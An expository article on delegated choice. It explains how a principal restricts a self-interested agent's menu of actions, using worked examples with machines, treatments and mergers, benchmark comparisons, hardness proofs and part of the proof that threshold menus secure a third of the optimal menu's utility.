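# Delegated Choice: How a Principal Can Guarantee Utility When a Self-Interested Agent Picks from a Menu of Actions

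## The problem: choosing what an agent may choose

Delegated choice is a problem in economic theory and theoretical computer science. A principal has the authority to decide on an action but cannot see how good each available action is. An agent can see this, but its preferences differ somewhat from the principal's. The principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well. It can only announce which actions the agent may take, and the agent then takes the one it likes best. Economists call the set of permitted actions a delegation set, or a menu, and the problem is to find a good one.

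*Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) gives two examples. In the first, a firm has to replace an expensive machine. The machine's operator, unlike the managers, knows which brand suits the job, but the firm pays for it. Without a limit, the operator would buy the best machine on the market even if the extra quality was worth little to the firm, so the firm sets a budget. In the second, a national health service relies on doctors to examine patients. A doctor who earns a share of a treatment's cost has a reason to favour expensive treatments, so the service can cap the price of the treatments the doctor may prescribe.

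Both rules are crude because they depend only on price, which the principal knows, and leave quality and efficacy entirely to the agent. Much of the theory is about how well a principal can do with rules this crude.

### The model

There are n actions. Action i has a nonnegative value v_i, which is the principal's utility if the agent takes that action. The principal knows the probability distribution of the values but not the values themselves, while the agent sees the whole list v = (v_1, ..., v_n). The agent's utility from action i is v_i + b_i, where the bias b_i is a fixed number that the principal also knows.

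The machine example has this form. If brand i has quality q_i and price p_i, the firm's utility is v_i = q_i − p_i. The operator's utility is q_i = v_i + p_i, so the bias is the price p_i. For the doctor, let treatment i have efficacy e_i and cost c_i. The service's utility is e_i − c_i. Suppose the doctor's is e_i + βc_i, where β reflects the doctor's cut. The bias is then (1 + β)c_i, because the doctor ignores the cost c_i that the service bears and also gains βc_i from it.

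The principal chooses a menu A, a subset of the n actions. The agent looks at the values and picks g(A, v), the action in A with the highest v_i + b_i. The principal's expected utility from the menu is the average value of that pick:

f(A) = E[v_{g(A, v)}]

The principal wants the menu that makes f(A) as large as possible. With n actions there are 2^n − 1 non-empty menus, which for 30 actions is already more than a billion. Only differences between biases matter, since adding the same number to every bias changes none of the agent's choices. (Some versions of the model add an outside option, an action the agent can take whatever the menu. It is absent here.)

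Three assumptions need some defence. One is commitment, which means that the principal announces the menu in advance and sticks to it. Without commitment, the agent's choice would only be advice, which the principal could learn from and then overrule. An agent that expected this would slant its advice in response. Economists study that situation separately, as cheap talk.

The second is the lack of payments. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, mention that a principal might avoid payments because an agent rewarded for doing one task well may neglect other tasks that nobody measures. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in their annotated reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, give the examples of public regulators, who can only accept or reject what private firms propose, and investors whose advisers have no contractual stake in the returns.

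Finally, an agent that is indifferent between two actions takes the one the principal prefers. This assumption can determine which menu is best. *Algorithmic Delegation*, an undated earlier manuscript by Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues, describes a firm whose operator chooses among machines priced at 1, 3 and 4, with three equally likely states of the world. The cheapest machine is worth 2, 5 and 6 in the three states, the middle one 4, 6 and 7, and the most expensive 7, 4 and 6. The firm's utility is this value minus the price, but the operator considers only the value. If the firm allows all three machines, its average utility is 10/3. If it allows only the cheapest and the most expensive, its average utility is 4, the highest any menu gives, provided the operator takes the cheapest machine in the third state, where both are worth 6. If the operator takes the most expensive one in that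 state instead, the average is only 3, and the firm would do better to allow all three.

The best menu in that example also leaves out the middle machine. No budget can do that, and the best budget gives the firm only 10/3.

### Three actions, seven menus

A smaller example shows how the parts of the model interact. From here on, A is an action, and braces mark a menu.

Action A has bias 0 and is worth 10 or 0 with equal chance. Action B has bias 4 and is always worth 5, so the agent gets 9 from it. Action C has bias 9.5 and is always worth 1, so the agent gets 10.5 from it.

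| Menu | Pick when A is worth 10 | Pick when A is worth 0 | Principal's expected utility f |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | A | A | 5 |
| {B} | B | B | 5 |
| {C} | C | C | 1 |
| {A, B} | A | B | 7.5 |
| {A, C} | C | C | 1 |
| {B, C} | C | C | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | C | C | 1 |

A and B are worth 5 each to the principal if only one is allowed. Allowing both is worth 7.5, because the agent takes A when A is good and B when it isn't. The action then depends on the state, even though the principal can't observe it. If the principal also allows C, the agent always takes it, because C gives the agent 10.5, more than any other action in either state. The principal then gets only 1. Allowing more actions lets the principal benefit from the agent's information, but it can also add an action the agent prefers in every state, which makes that information useless to the principal.

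The harm from allowing C depends on the size of its bias. If the bias were below 8, the agent would never take C while B was on the menu, and allowing C would do no harm. At 8.5, the agent gets 9.5 from C, which is less than from a good A but more than from B, so {A, B, C} is worth 5.5 to the principal. With the same bias, adding C to {A} raises the principal's utility from 5 to 5.5, because the agent takes C, which is worth 1, when A is worthless. The principal therefore cannot judge actions one at a time, since an action that improves one menu can make another worse.

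B is a useful fallback only because its bias is moderate. If its bias were 6, the agent would get 11 from B and choose it even when A was worth 10, so {A, B} would be worth no more than B alone.

Whether delegation helps the principal also depends on what the agent's private information is about. In the example, the agent knows something about A that both parties care about. Khodabakhsh and colleagues consider the reverse case in the same early manuscript, where everyone knows the shared value of each action and the agent has private knowledge only of a distortion that benefits the agent and hurts the principal. They prove that the principal then does best by imposing a single action without consulting the agent.

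### Why a menu is enough

The principal could also ask the agent to report what it has seen, and commit to a rule that turns reports into actions. However elaborate the rule, it can't achieve anything that a menu of allowed actions can't, as long as it involves no randomness.

Under any such rule, there is a set of actions that some report would produce. The agent knows the rule, so it can bring about any action in this set, and only those, by choosing its report. It will therefore get its favourite action in the set, just as it would if the principal offered the set as a menu. In the example, the principal might promise to take A if the agent reports that A is good and B if it reports that A is bad. This is equivalent to offering the menu {A, B}, and the agent reports honestly because that gets it the action it prefers. If the principal instead promises C after a bad report, the agent will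 always report that A is bad, just as it always picks C from {A, C}.

This is the taxation principle, which Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, credit to Roger Guesnerie and Jean-Charles Rochet. It applies well beyond delegation. For example, a monopolist who asks customers about their tastes and then assigns each a quantity and a price could get the same result by posting a price list.

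A rule that can randomize is equivalent to a menu of lotteries over actions, and such a menu can give the principal more than any menu of plain actions. Suppose we raise B's bias in the example to 6 and add an action D that is worth nothing to either party. No menu of plain actions now gives the principal more than 5. But the principal can offer a choice between A and a lottery that yields B with probability 0.9 and D otherwise. The chance of D lowers the agent's expected utility from the lottery to 9.9, which is slightly less than it gets from a good A and far more than it gets from a worthless one. The agent therefore takes A when A is good and the lottery when it isn't, which gives the principal an expected utility of 7.25.

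This scheme depends heavily on the principal's commitment to the lottery. Once the agent asks for the lottery, the principal knows that A is worthless and would rather cancel the draw and take B. An agent that expected this would ask for the lottery every time.

Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart restrict attention to deterministic rules, which leaves the principal worse off in some cases. But such rules are simple to use, since a firm can give the operator a list of approved machines and never discuss the matter again.

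### From actions on a line to separate actions

The economist Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in his 1978 doctoral thesis and a 1984 paper. The action in this literature is usually a number, such as a price or an amount to invest. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the version that has become standard. The state of the world is a number θ between 0 and 1, which only the agent sees. If the action is a, the principal loses (a − θ)² and the agent loses (a − θ − b)². The principal wants the action to equal the state, and the agent always wants it to be higher by b, as an empire-building manager always wants to invest somewhat more than headquarters does.

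Suppose every state is equally likely and the principal sets a cap c on the action. When the cap doesn't bind, the agent picks its preferred action, which is higher than the principal's by b. The cap binds in all states from c − b up to 1, so the action is c in all of them. The best single action for those states is their average, so c = (1 + c − b)/2, which gives c = 1 − b. With a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and the agent gets what it wants in 80% of states. With a bias of 0.3, the cap is 0.7 and the share falls to 40%. If the bias is 0.5 or more, the principal does best to fix the action at one half and give the agent no choice.

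The agent gets less discretion as its bias grows. Holmström showed this more generally for menus that are intervals, and later writers named it the ally principle. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that an interval is the best menu when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise the best menu can have gaps, and Armstrong and Vickers note that the ally principle can then fail, so an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's may get less freedom.

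In many decisions, the options are not points on a line. Armstrong and Vickers's 2010 paper in *Econometrica* starts from merger policy, where a firm proposes one merger out of several it might pursue. Suppose one merger would add 10 to the firm's profits and cost consumers 4, while another would add 5 to profits and 3 to consumers' welfare. If the authority approves any merger with a positive total gain, it gets the first, worth 6, because the firm prefers it. If it approves only mergers that don't harm consumers, it gets the second, worth 8. But when only the first merger is feasible, the stricter rule blocks it and the authority gets nothing.

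In their model, each project has a payoff for the agent and a payoff for the principal, and only the agent knows which projects are available. They prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that it would accept if nothing else were available.

In 2018 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg used this model to ask what fraction of an ideal outcome a simple rule could guarantee, rather than what form the best rule takes. In 2024 Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart asked the same kind of question about a principal who offers a menu of separate actions with known biases. The assumption of known biases is important. The early manuscript *Algorithmic Delegation* proves that if the two parties' utilities can vary with the state in any way, no fast algorithm can guarantee the principal even a fixed share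 of what the best menu would give, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Even with that assumption, the model covers more than managers and doctors. A shop deciding which fixed-price goods to stock is also choosing a menu, and the customer picks from it according to tastes the shop cannot see. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) treats delegation, stocking, and pricing goods for a customer who will buy just one as instances of a single problem.

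### Allowing actions and checking proposals

Unlike the firm with the budget, Armstrong and Vickers's merger authority can verify how a proposal would affect profits and consumers, and its rule can depend on what it finds. The principal in the 2024 model never learns the value of what the agent picks, or learns it too late, so it can only allow or forbid each action.

The principal can do much better by inspecting the agent's proposal than by only restricting the menu. Suppose there are two actions, each independently worth 10 or 0 to the principal with equal chance, and the agent has no bias toward the first and a bias of 20 toward the second. If both are on the menu, the agent always takes the second, which gives the principal 5 on average, the same as offering either action alone. If the principal instead inspects the proposal and accepts it only when it is worth 10, the agent proposes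 the second action when it is good, and otherwise the first if that is good. The principal then gets 10 unless both actions are worthless, for an average of 7.5. The agent's bias now affects only which action it proposes when both are good.

Whether a principal can check an agent's report depends on the setting. Hajiaghayi and Shin think it is reasonable to assume the principal can check where carrying out the action would expose a false report, or where the agent has a reputation to lose. They think the assumption is much less reasonable for one-off dealings, or where verification is expensive, as with a government policy. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), by Hajiaghayi and three colleagues, studies an intermediate case in which the principal can verify an action's utilities for a fee, so an agent who thinks an inspection is unlikely may misreport what it has found.

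## Benchmarks: full information, the best menu and the optimal configuration

A guarantee that a simple rule always gives the principal at least a third of the best possible utility means little until we define "best possible". It could mean what the principal would get if it knew every value, or the most it can get when an agent chooses from a menu. The first can be so much larger than the second that a third of the second is easy to secure while a third of the first is impossible.

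Tim Roughgarden's *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2014) treats the benchmark as the main difference between this style of analysis and the traditional search for an optimal rule. The analyst fixes a benchmark, usually one that no permitted rule can fully reach, and looks for a permitted rule that comes close. If a simple rule comes close, choosing it loses little performance, but if none does, any good solution has to be complicated. An optimal rule is therefore useful even if it is too complex to adopt, and a later survey by Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen, *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018), calls its performance a yardstick for other designs.

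### The first-best

The most demanding benchmark is the first-best, which is the expected utility of a principal that sees all the values and picks the action itself:

E[max_i v_i]

No menu can beat this, because the agent's pick is never worth more than the best action, but some menus match it. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, a principal who saw the values would take A when it was worth 10 and B otherwise, for an average of 7.5. The menu {A, B} gives the same average. If B's bias rises from 4 to 6, the first-best is still 7.5, since it doesn't depend on the biases, but the best menu gives only 5.

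The gap can be much larger. Khodabakhsh and colleagues describe a case with n actions, each independently worth just under 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise worth nothing. Action i has bias i. Any two biases differ by at least 1 and any two values by less than 1, so the agent always takes the highest-numbered action on the menu. Every menu therefore gives the principal just under 1/n in expectation. The first-best is just under 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, the probability that at least one action has positive value.

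With 10 actions, the first-best is about 0.65 and every menu gives at most 0.1. With 100 actions, the first-best is about 0.63 and every menu gives at most 0.01. The first-best hardly changes as the number of actions n grows, while the utility from a menu shrinks towards zero, so their ratio grows in proportion to n.

It can't grow faster than that, because the largest of n nonnegative values is at most their sum, so the first-best is at most n times the highest expected value of any single action. The principal can get this expected value by allowing only that action. This guarantees the principal at least 1/n of the first-best, and the example proves that no way of choosing menus can improve on that guarantee by more than a constant factor.

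Hajiaghayi and Shin therefore call it hopeless to compete with the first-best when the principal can only allow or forbid actions. In the same example, a principal that can check proposals would get the whole first-best by accepting only actions worth nearly 1. The Kleinbergs' *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) shows that such a principal can get half the utility of one that searches for itself with the same effort as the agent.

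### The optimal menu

The optimal menu A* is a more useful benchmark for a principal that can't check anything. It gives the principal the highest expected utility, f(A*), of any menu when the agent chooses.

The optimal-menu benchmark can be very low. In the example with 10 actions, every menu is optimal, so a principal that picks a menu blindly gets 100% of the benchmark but only about 15% of what it would get with full information. A guarantee relative to the optimal menu therefore doesn't show that delegation works well. A firm deciding whether to hire its own expert or pay for inspections also needs to know what it would get with full information.

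The two comparisons combine in a simple way. For any menu A,

f(A) / E[max_i v_i] = (f(A) / f(A*)) × (f(A*) / E[max_i v_i])

A better method of choosing menus can raise f(A)/f(A*) but cannot change f(A*)/E[max_i v_i], which depends on how the agent's preferences differ from the principal's and on the menu being the principal's only instrument.

Other benchmarks, such as the best menu of lotteries, lie between these two. In the earlier lottery example, a principal that allows only A gets 5. That is 100% of what the best plain menu gives, 69% of the 7.25 from the lottery menu, and 67% of the first-best of 7.5. Khodabakhsh and colleagues measure their rules against the best plain menu.

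### Utility configuration

With a menu, the principal either includes or excludes each action. Bowers and colleagues define a more general problem, utility configuration, in which the principal chooses one of up to m settings for each of n actions. Setting j of action i fixes a joint probability distribution F_ij over the agent's utility u_i^A and the principal's utility u_i^P from that action. A configuration C = (C_1, ..., C_n) lists one setting for each action.

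Once the principal has chosen a configuration, chance draws a pair of utilities for each action, independently of the other actions. The agent sees its own utilities and takes the action i*(C) that gives it the most. The principal's expected utility is

E[u^P_{i*(C)}]

The benchmark is the configuration that maximizes this, given how the agent responds. Bowers and colleagues require the principal's utilities to be nonnegative so that ratios make sense. The agent's utilities can take any value, because only their order affects the agent's choice.

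Delegated choice is the case where each action has two settings, in the menu or out of it. If action i is in, the pair (u_i^A, u_i^P) is (v_i + b_i, v_i). If it is out, the pair is (−∞, 0), so the agent never takes it. The optimal configuration is then the optimal menu.

In the pricing problem, a seller sets prices for n items and a buyer wants at most one of them. Each possible price for an item is a setting. If the item is worth w_i to the buyer and costs p_i, the pair is (w_i − p_i, p_i) when w_i is at least p_i, and (0, 0) otherwise. An infinite price takes the item off sale. The seller has infinitely many settings because a price can be any number. Bowers and colleagues reduce them to a finite grid using a result from Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis's *Extreme-Value Theorems for Optimal Multidimensional Pricing* (2011). A fine enough grid loses only a small fraction of the revenue.

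In the assortment problem, where prices are fixed, a stocked item has the same pair of utilities as in the pricing problem, and an item left out has the pair (−∞, 0).

Suppose a shop can stock two goods. The buyer values the first at 12 or 0 with equal chance and the second always at 7, and the prices are 10 and 4. If the shop stocks both, the buyer always takes the second, which leaves a surplus of 3, while the first leaves at most 2. The shop then earns 4. If it stocks only the first, it earns 5 on average, which is the most it can earn at these prices. If the shop could also set prices, it could charge 12 and 7. The buyer would then take the first good when it is worth 12 and the second otherwise, assuming ties are broken in the shop's favor, and the shop would earn 9.5 on average. Earning 5 is therefore optimal when prices are fixed, but only a little more than half of what the shop could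 earn by setting them.

Khodabakhsh and colleagues had already fitted the assortment problem into their model, in which biases are fixed and known. Multiplying all of the buyer's utilities by a tiny positive number ε doesn't change the buyer's choices, so we can give item i the value p_i + εw_i and the bias −(1 + ε)p_i. The agent (the buyer) then has utility ε(w_i − p_i), and the principal (the shop) has utility equal to the price plus a negligible amount. The most expensive items have the most negative biases because a high price is good for the shop and bad for the buyer.

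### Why the benchmark is hard to compute

A given menu's expected value to the principal is easy to compute when the values are independent and each has finitely many possibilities. We can add the actions one at a time, tracking the probability of each level of the agent's best utility and the principal's average utility at that level. Finding the best menu among the 2^n − 1 candidates is the hard part.

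Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that finding the optimal menu is NP-hard, even with independent values and no outside option. This means that no algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem, unless P = NP. The large number of candidate menus doesn't by itself make the problem hard, since computers can quickly find the shortest route between two cities even when there are a huge number of routes.

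The proof starts from integer partition, which is known to be NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly half of the list's total. The proof converts any such list into a delegation problem whose optimal menu reveals the answer.

One action in the delegation problem, the prize, has no bias and is worth either nothing or a very large amount, with equal chance. Each number in the list also gets its own action, which has a large bias and is usually worthless but occasionally worth 1. When the prize is worthless, the agent takes a number action if the menu has any, and the principal gets 1 if at least one of them is good. The number actions are therefore a useful fallback, but each also has a tiny chance of being worth very slightly more than 1, which is just enough to draw the agent away from a good prize. The principal then loses almost the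 whole prize.

Both chances are larger for larger numbers. The expected harm from the number actions is very nearly the sum of an amount for each one on the menu. The expected benefit grows more slowly as the principal allows more of them, because having two good fallbacks at once is no better than having one. Let s be the sum of the numbers whose actions are on the menu, and C the sum of the whole list. With the right probabilities, the benefit minus the harm is proportional to s(C − s), apart from negligible terms, and this is largest when s is exactly half of C.

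For the list 3, 5, 6, 8, the principal can allow the actions for 3 and 8. Then s = 11, and s(C − s) reaches its maximum of 121. For the list 2, 2, 3, 5, no selection adds up to 6, so the principal can get at most 5 × 7 = 35 instead of 36. A fast method for computing the optimal menu's utility would therefore also quickly determine whether a list can be split into two parts with equal sums.

These differences are tiny compared with the prize. The menu containing only the prize already gives nearly all of the optimal utility. So the proof rules out a fast method for finding the exact optimum. It does not rule out a fast method for getting within 1% of it, which Bowers and colleagues have since found.

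The idea for the proof came from work on pricing. Chen, Diakonikolas and colleagues found in *The Complexity of Optimal Multidimensional Pricing* (2013) that the best prices for a buyer who wants one item are NP-hard to compute if each item can have three possible values to the buyer, even if the values are independent. A fast algorithm exists when each item has two possible values. Bowers and colleagues adapted the delegation proof to assortments, so all three instances of utility configuration are NP-hard.

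If values are correlated, even a rough approximation can be hard. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that, for some constant factor, no fast algorithm can guarantee a menu within that factor of the optimum unless P = NP. Their theorem doesn't specify the constant, and it holds even without an outside option. This time they start from the problem of choosing as few nodes of a network as possible so that every link has a chosen node on at least one end. Each node becomes an action. The principal gains a good deal if the menu includes at least one end of every link, but loses a little utility for each action it allows, so it wants to cover the links with as few actions as possible. The values have to be correlated because the actions at the two ends of a link must be good in the same state.

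Finding a near-optimal menu is much harder when the buyer can leave without buying. In *The Approximability of Assortment Optimization under Ranking Preferences*, Aouad, Farias and colleagues (2018) consider customers who each have a ranked list of goods they would accept and who leave if the shop stocks none of them. A customer's tastes for different goods can be correlated in any way. They prove that, with n goods, no fast algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best menu, for any fixed ε above zero, unless P = NP. Stocking only the best good guarantees a factor of n, so a fast algorithm can hardly improve on that in the worst case.

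The prices in their proof are extreme. With 10 goods, the most expensive costs 10^18 times as much as the cheapest, and the customers who would buy it are correspondingly rare. But the problem is still hard when prices are realistic. Aouad and colleagues also prove that it is hard to approximate within some constant factor even when there are only two different prices and all customer types are equally common.

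We can prove a guarantee relative to a benchmark such as f(A*) without computing it, because an upper bound on it is enough. The factor-n argument above, for example, bounds the first-best, and therefore f(A*), by a sum of expected values. Khodabakhsh and colleagues use a finer bound to show that a simple cap on bias can secure a third of f(A*) when values are independent.

### Multiplicative, additive and regret guarantees

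We can also measure how close a menu comes to a benchmark in more than one way. A multiplicative guarantee has the form f(A) ≥ f(A*)/c. It is the same whether the principal counts in pounds or pence, but it depends on where zero is. If we add 1 to every value in the example with 10 actions, the agent's choices don't change, but the first-best becomes about 1.65 and every menu gives about 1.1, so the factor between them falls from 6.5 to 1.5. For this reason, *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* considers only objectives for which ratios are meaningful. Ratios are meaningful for revenue but probably not for a satisfaction score from 1 to 10.

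An additive guarantee has the form f(A) ≥ f(A*) − ε. It doesn't depend on where zero is, and in the example the gap is 0.55 both before and after the change. But it does depend on the units, so theorists usually scale the values to lie between 0 and 1. It is also worthless when the benchmark is no larger than ε. If the optimal menu gives 0.04, a menu that gives 0 meets the guarantee for ε = 0.05.

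On a scale from 0 to 1, a menu that gives 95% of the optimum is always within 0.05 of it, but the reverse doesn't hold, so Bowers and colleagues count their multiplicative result for pricing as an improvement on Cai and Daskalakis's additive one. In some problems the two kinds of guarantee complement each other. Khodabakhsh and colleagues find that when values are independent and the agent has an unpredictable outside option, caps on bias do badly in multiplicative terms only if the optimal utility is tiny compared with the largest possible value. In that case, almost any menu is close to optimal in additive terms.

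Regret compares the principal's utility with full information in each state separately. For menu A and values v, it is

max_i v_i − v_{g(A, v)}

where g(A, v) is still the agent's pick. The average regret is simply the first-best minus f(A). The worst-case regret is the largest regret in any possible state, and a principal can work it out without knowing how likely the states are.

Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, describe regret as the payoff a principal forgoes because of the agent's private information, and trace its use as a criterion to Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage around 1950. They recommend it for a principal that faces a kind of decision for the first time or oversees many decisions with little in common. For example, a university that approves hiring in all its departments learns little about the market for economists from last year's search for a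 chemist.

A more cautious principal might look at the lowest utility it could get and ignore what it would have got with full information. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) evaluates rules by their lowest expected payoff across all distributions of the state. In He and colleagues' model, where the action is a number and the principal wants it to match the state, this is equivalent to using worst-case regret, because a fully informed principal would lose nothing in any state.

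With separate actions, the benchmarks can differ. Suppose there are only two actions: A is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, while B is always worth 5 and has a bias of 6. If both are on the menu, the agent always takes B, so the principal is effectively choosing between offering only A and offering only B. The first-best is 9.5.

| Menu | Expected utility | Share of the optimal menu's utility | Share of the first-best | Worst-case regret | Lowest utility |
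|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 9 | 100% | 95% | 5 | 0 |
| {B} | 5 | 56% | 53% | 5 | 5 |

A is much better on average. The two have equal worst-case regret, since each can turn out 5 worse than the other, and this would hold even if A failed only one time in a million. B's lowest possible utility is higher. A principal that trusts its probabilities has no reason to allow B here, but one that has no idea how often A fails might well prefer B.

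If every action is worthless in some state, every menu has a lowest utility of zero, so lowest utility cannot distinguish between menus. Worst-case regret can still distinguish between them, because regret in that state is zero and the comparison depends on the other states.

A principal without probabilities can use benchmarks other than full information. *Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization* (2020) discusses a condition that such a benchmark should meet. If a rule does well against the benchmark in every state, it should also do well on average compared with the best rule for the true distribution, whatever that distribution is. Many benchmarks meet this condition, so the analyst needs a further reason to choose one.

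## Threshold menus and the one-third guarantee

Finding the optimal menu is NP-hard, but a principal can quickly find the best menu of a simpler kind. A threshold menu allows every action whose bias is at most some cutoff t and forbids the rest:

A_t = {i : b_i ≤ t}

As the cutoff rises, the menu changes only when the cutoff reaches the bias of another action, so n actions produce at most n different non-empty threshold menus to compare.

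Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that if the values are independent and the agent has no outside option, the best threshold menu gives the principal at least a third of what the optimal menu A* would give:

max_t f(A_t) ≥ f(A*) / 3

The same is true if the agent has an outside option whose value is fixed. The benchmark is the best menu of plain actions, not the first-best. The first-best can be about n times what any menu gives. If a firm sets the best budget, no list of approved machines would give it more than three times as much.

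### Budgets, price caps and price floors

Many ordinary rules are threshold menus. A machine's bias is its price, so a budget allows exactly the machines whose bias is at most the budget. A treatment's bias, (1 + β)c_i, rises with its cost, so a cap on cost is a threshold menu whatever the doctor's cut β is. The health service needs to know β only to set the cap, because β affects which allowed treatment the doctor chooses.

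For a shop with fixed prices, the most expensive goods have the lowest biases. With a threshold menu, the shop therefore stocks every good that costs at least a certain amount. Retail researchers call this a revenue-ordered assortment. Khodabakhsh and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Kalyan Talluri and Garrett van Ryzin that such an assortment is optimal if customers choose according to the multinomial logit model, which is especially common in retail research.

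Computer scientists often use approximation theorems to explain why simple rules are so widespread, and Khodabakhsh and colleagues present their theorem in the same way. A guarantee of one third supports that explanation fairly weakly, since few firms would knowingly give up two thirds of the utility they could have, but this is the worst case, and a budget can do much better. A principal willing to use an arbitrary list of actions doesn't need a threshold, because the newer method of Bowers and colleagues can get as close to the optimal menu as the principal likes. The one-third guarantee is therefore mainly useful for judging rules simple enough to state in a sentence.

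### An example to accompany the proof

In the earlier example with machines priced at 1, 3 and 4, a single state of the world determined the quality of all three, so their values weren't independent. In the next example the values are independent, and a machine with two possible qualities is equally likely to have either.

| Machine | Price | Quality | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 4 | 24 or 4 | 20 or 0 |
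| Middle | 16 | 25 or 21 | 9 or 5 |
| Expensive | 20 | 22 | 2 |

The operator always takes the machine with the highest quality. The best menu consists of the cheap machine and the expensive one. The operator then takes the cheap machine when its quality is 24 and the expensive one otherwise. The firm gets 20 in the first case and 2 in the second, for an average of 11.

No budget produces this menu, because any budget that covers the expensive machine also covers the middle one. This is a problem because the operator buys the middle machine whenever its quality is 25, even if the cheap machine is good. A budget of 4 gives the firm 10, a budget of 16 gives 10.75, and a budget of 20 gives 10. The best budget, 16, therefore secures 98% of the optimal utility. The proof must show that some cutoff secures at least a third of the optimal utility in every case, even though we know almost nothing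 about the optimal menu.

### Splitting the optimal utility

Let u be the highest bias of any action in the optimal menu A*. The agent gets at least u from this menu whatever the values are, because it can take the action with bias u, whose value is never negative.

Write g* for the agent's pick from A*. We can split the principal's utility from this pick into two parts:

v_{g*} = (v_{g*} + b_{g*} − u) + (u − b_{g*})

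The expression in the first bracket is the amount by which the agent's utility exceeds u. It can't be negative, since the agent always gets at least u. The expression in the second bracket is the difference between the highest bias on the menu and the bias of the action the agent takes, which can't be negative either. Let S be the average of the first expression and D the average of the second. Khodabakhsh and colleagues call S the surplus and D the bias difference. Then

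f(A*) = S + D

For the firm, u is the price of the most expensive machine on the best menu. The surplus is the quality of the machine the operator buys minus this top price, and the bias difference is what the firm saves when the operator buys something cheaper. In the example, the top price is 20. When the cheap machine is good, the operator buys a machine of quality 24 for 4, so the surplus is 4 and the saving is 16. When it is bad, the operator buys a machine of quality 22 for 20, so the surplus is 2 and there is no saving. The average surplus S is 3 and the average saving D is 8, which add up to 11.

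The split is useful because the operator cares about the surplus but not the saving. The firm can rely on the operator to seek the highest possible quality. But the operator has no interest in keeping the price down, so the firm has to restrict the menu to protect its savings.

### A cutoff at u secures the surplus

The threshold menu A_u contains every action in A*, and perhaps others whose biases are at most u. Let g be the agent's pick from A_u. The agent has at least as many options as before, so it gets at least as much utility:

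v_g + b_g ≥ v_{g*} + b_{g*}

The bias of the new pick is at most u, so its value to the principal satisfies

v_g ≥ v_{g*} + b_{g*} − u

The right-hand side is the surplus for these values. Since the inequality holds for all values, it also holds on average, so f(A_u) ≥ S.

If the firm sets its budget at the top price of the best menu, the operator can still buy any machine on that menu, so quality won't fall. The firm pays at most the top price, so it gets at least the surplus. But it may lose all of its savings, because the extra machines may tempt the operator away from cheap ones. In the example, this argument shows only that a budget of 20 gets the firm at least 3, although it actually gets 10.

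### Replacing the unwanted actions with a single fixed one

To protect the bias difference, the principal needs a cutoff t below u. The menu A_t then contains both wanted actions, which are in the optimal menu, and unwanted actions, which are not. Let W be the set of wanted actions in A_t. There may be many unwanted actions, and their values are random, so it is hard to determine directly how often the agent will choose one over a wanted action.

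Because the actions' values are independent, we can treat the values of the unwanted actions as drawn first and those of the wanted actions as drawn afterwards. Each possible first draw gives the principal some expected utility, averaged over the values still to come. The average of these expected utilities over all possible first draws is f(A_t). They can't all exceed their average, so at least one first draw gives the principal an expected utility of at most f(A_t).

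Now fix the values of the unwanted actions at that draw. Because the values are independent, this doesn't affect the distribution of the wanted actions' values. The agent now has a constant favourite among the unwanted actions, which we can call k, and it will never choose any of the others. We can delete the others without changing anything, which leaves

f(A_t) ≥ f(W ∪ {k})

where k has a fixed, nonnegative value and a bias of at most t.

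In the example, a budget of 16 allows the wanted cheap machine and the unwanted middle one. If the middle machine's quality is 25, the operator always buys it and the firm gets 9. If its quality is 21, the firm gets 20 or 5, depending on the cheap machine, for an average of 12.5. We fix the quality at 25 because 9 is below the overall average of 10.75.

The principal can therefore treat all the unwanted actions as a single alternative to the wanted ones, with a fixed appeal to the agent. The real menu is at least as good as this simplified one. This is the only step of the proof that needs independence. If values were correlated, fixing the unwanted actions at a bad draw could also make the wanted actions worse than usual, and we could no longer compare the simplified menu with the optimal one.

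### Securing half of the bias difference

What the simplified menu gives the principal depends on the agent's utility from k.

Suppose first that the agent gets at least u from k. Then it gets at least u from whatever it picks, since k is always available. Every action on the menu has a bias of at most t, so the pick is worth at least u − t to the principal. In the firm's case, the operator can always find a machine within the budget whose quality is at least the old top price. The operator may choose the unwanted machine over better bargains, but the firm still gets at least the difference between the old top price and its budget.

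Now suppose that the agent gets less than u from k. The agent's pick from the optimal menu always gives it at least u, so it prefers that pick to k. Whenever the pick from the optimal menu has a bias of at most t, it is still available under the cutoff, and the agent takes it again. It is worth at least u − b_{g*} to the principal, because the surplus is never negative. At other times, when the pick from the optimal menu is no longer available, the principal gets at least zero. Let D_t be the part of D that comes from picks with a bias of at most t:

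D_t = E[(u − b_{g*}) · 1{b_{g*} ≤ t}]

The factor 1{b_{g*} ≤ t} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In this case the principal gets at least D_t. The same reasoning applies if A_t contains no unwanted actions. Whichever case holds, we have

f(A_t) ≥ min(u − t, D_t)

A cutoff can therefore fail in only two ways. If it is too close to u, the agent may choose an unwanted action that has a high bias but gives the principal very little utility. If it is too low, it may exclude most of the actions that produced the bias difference.

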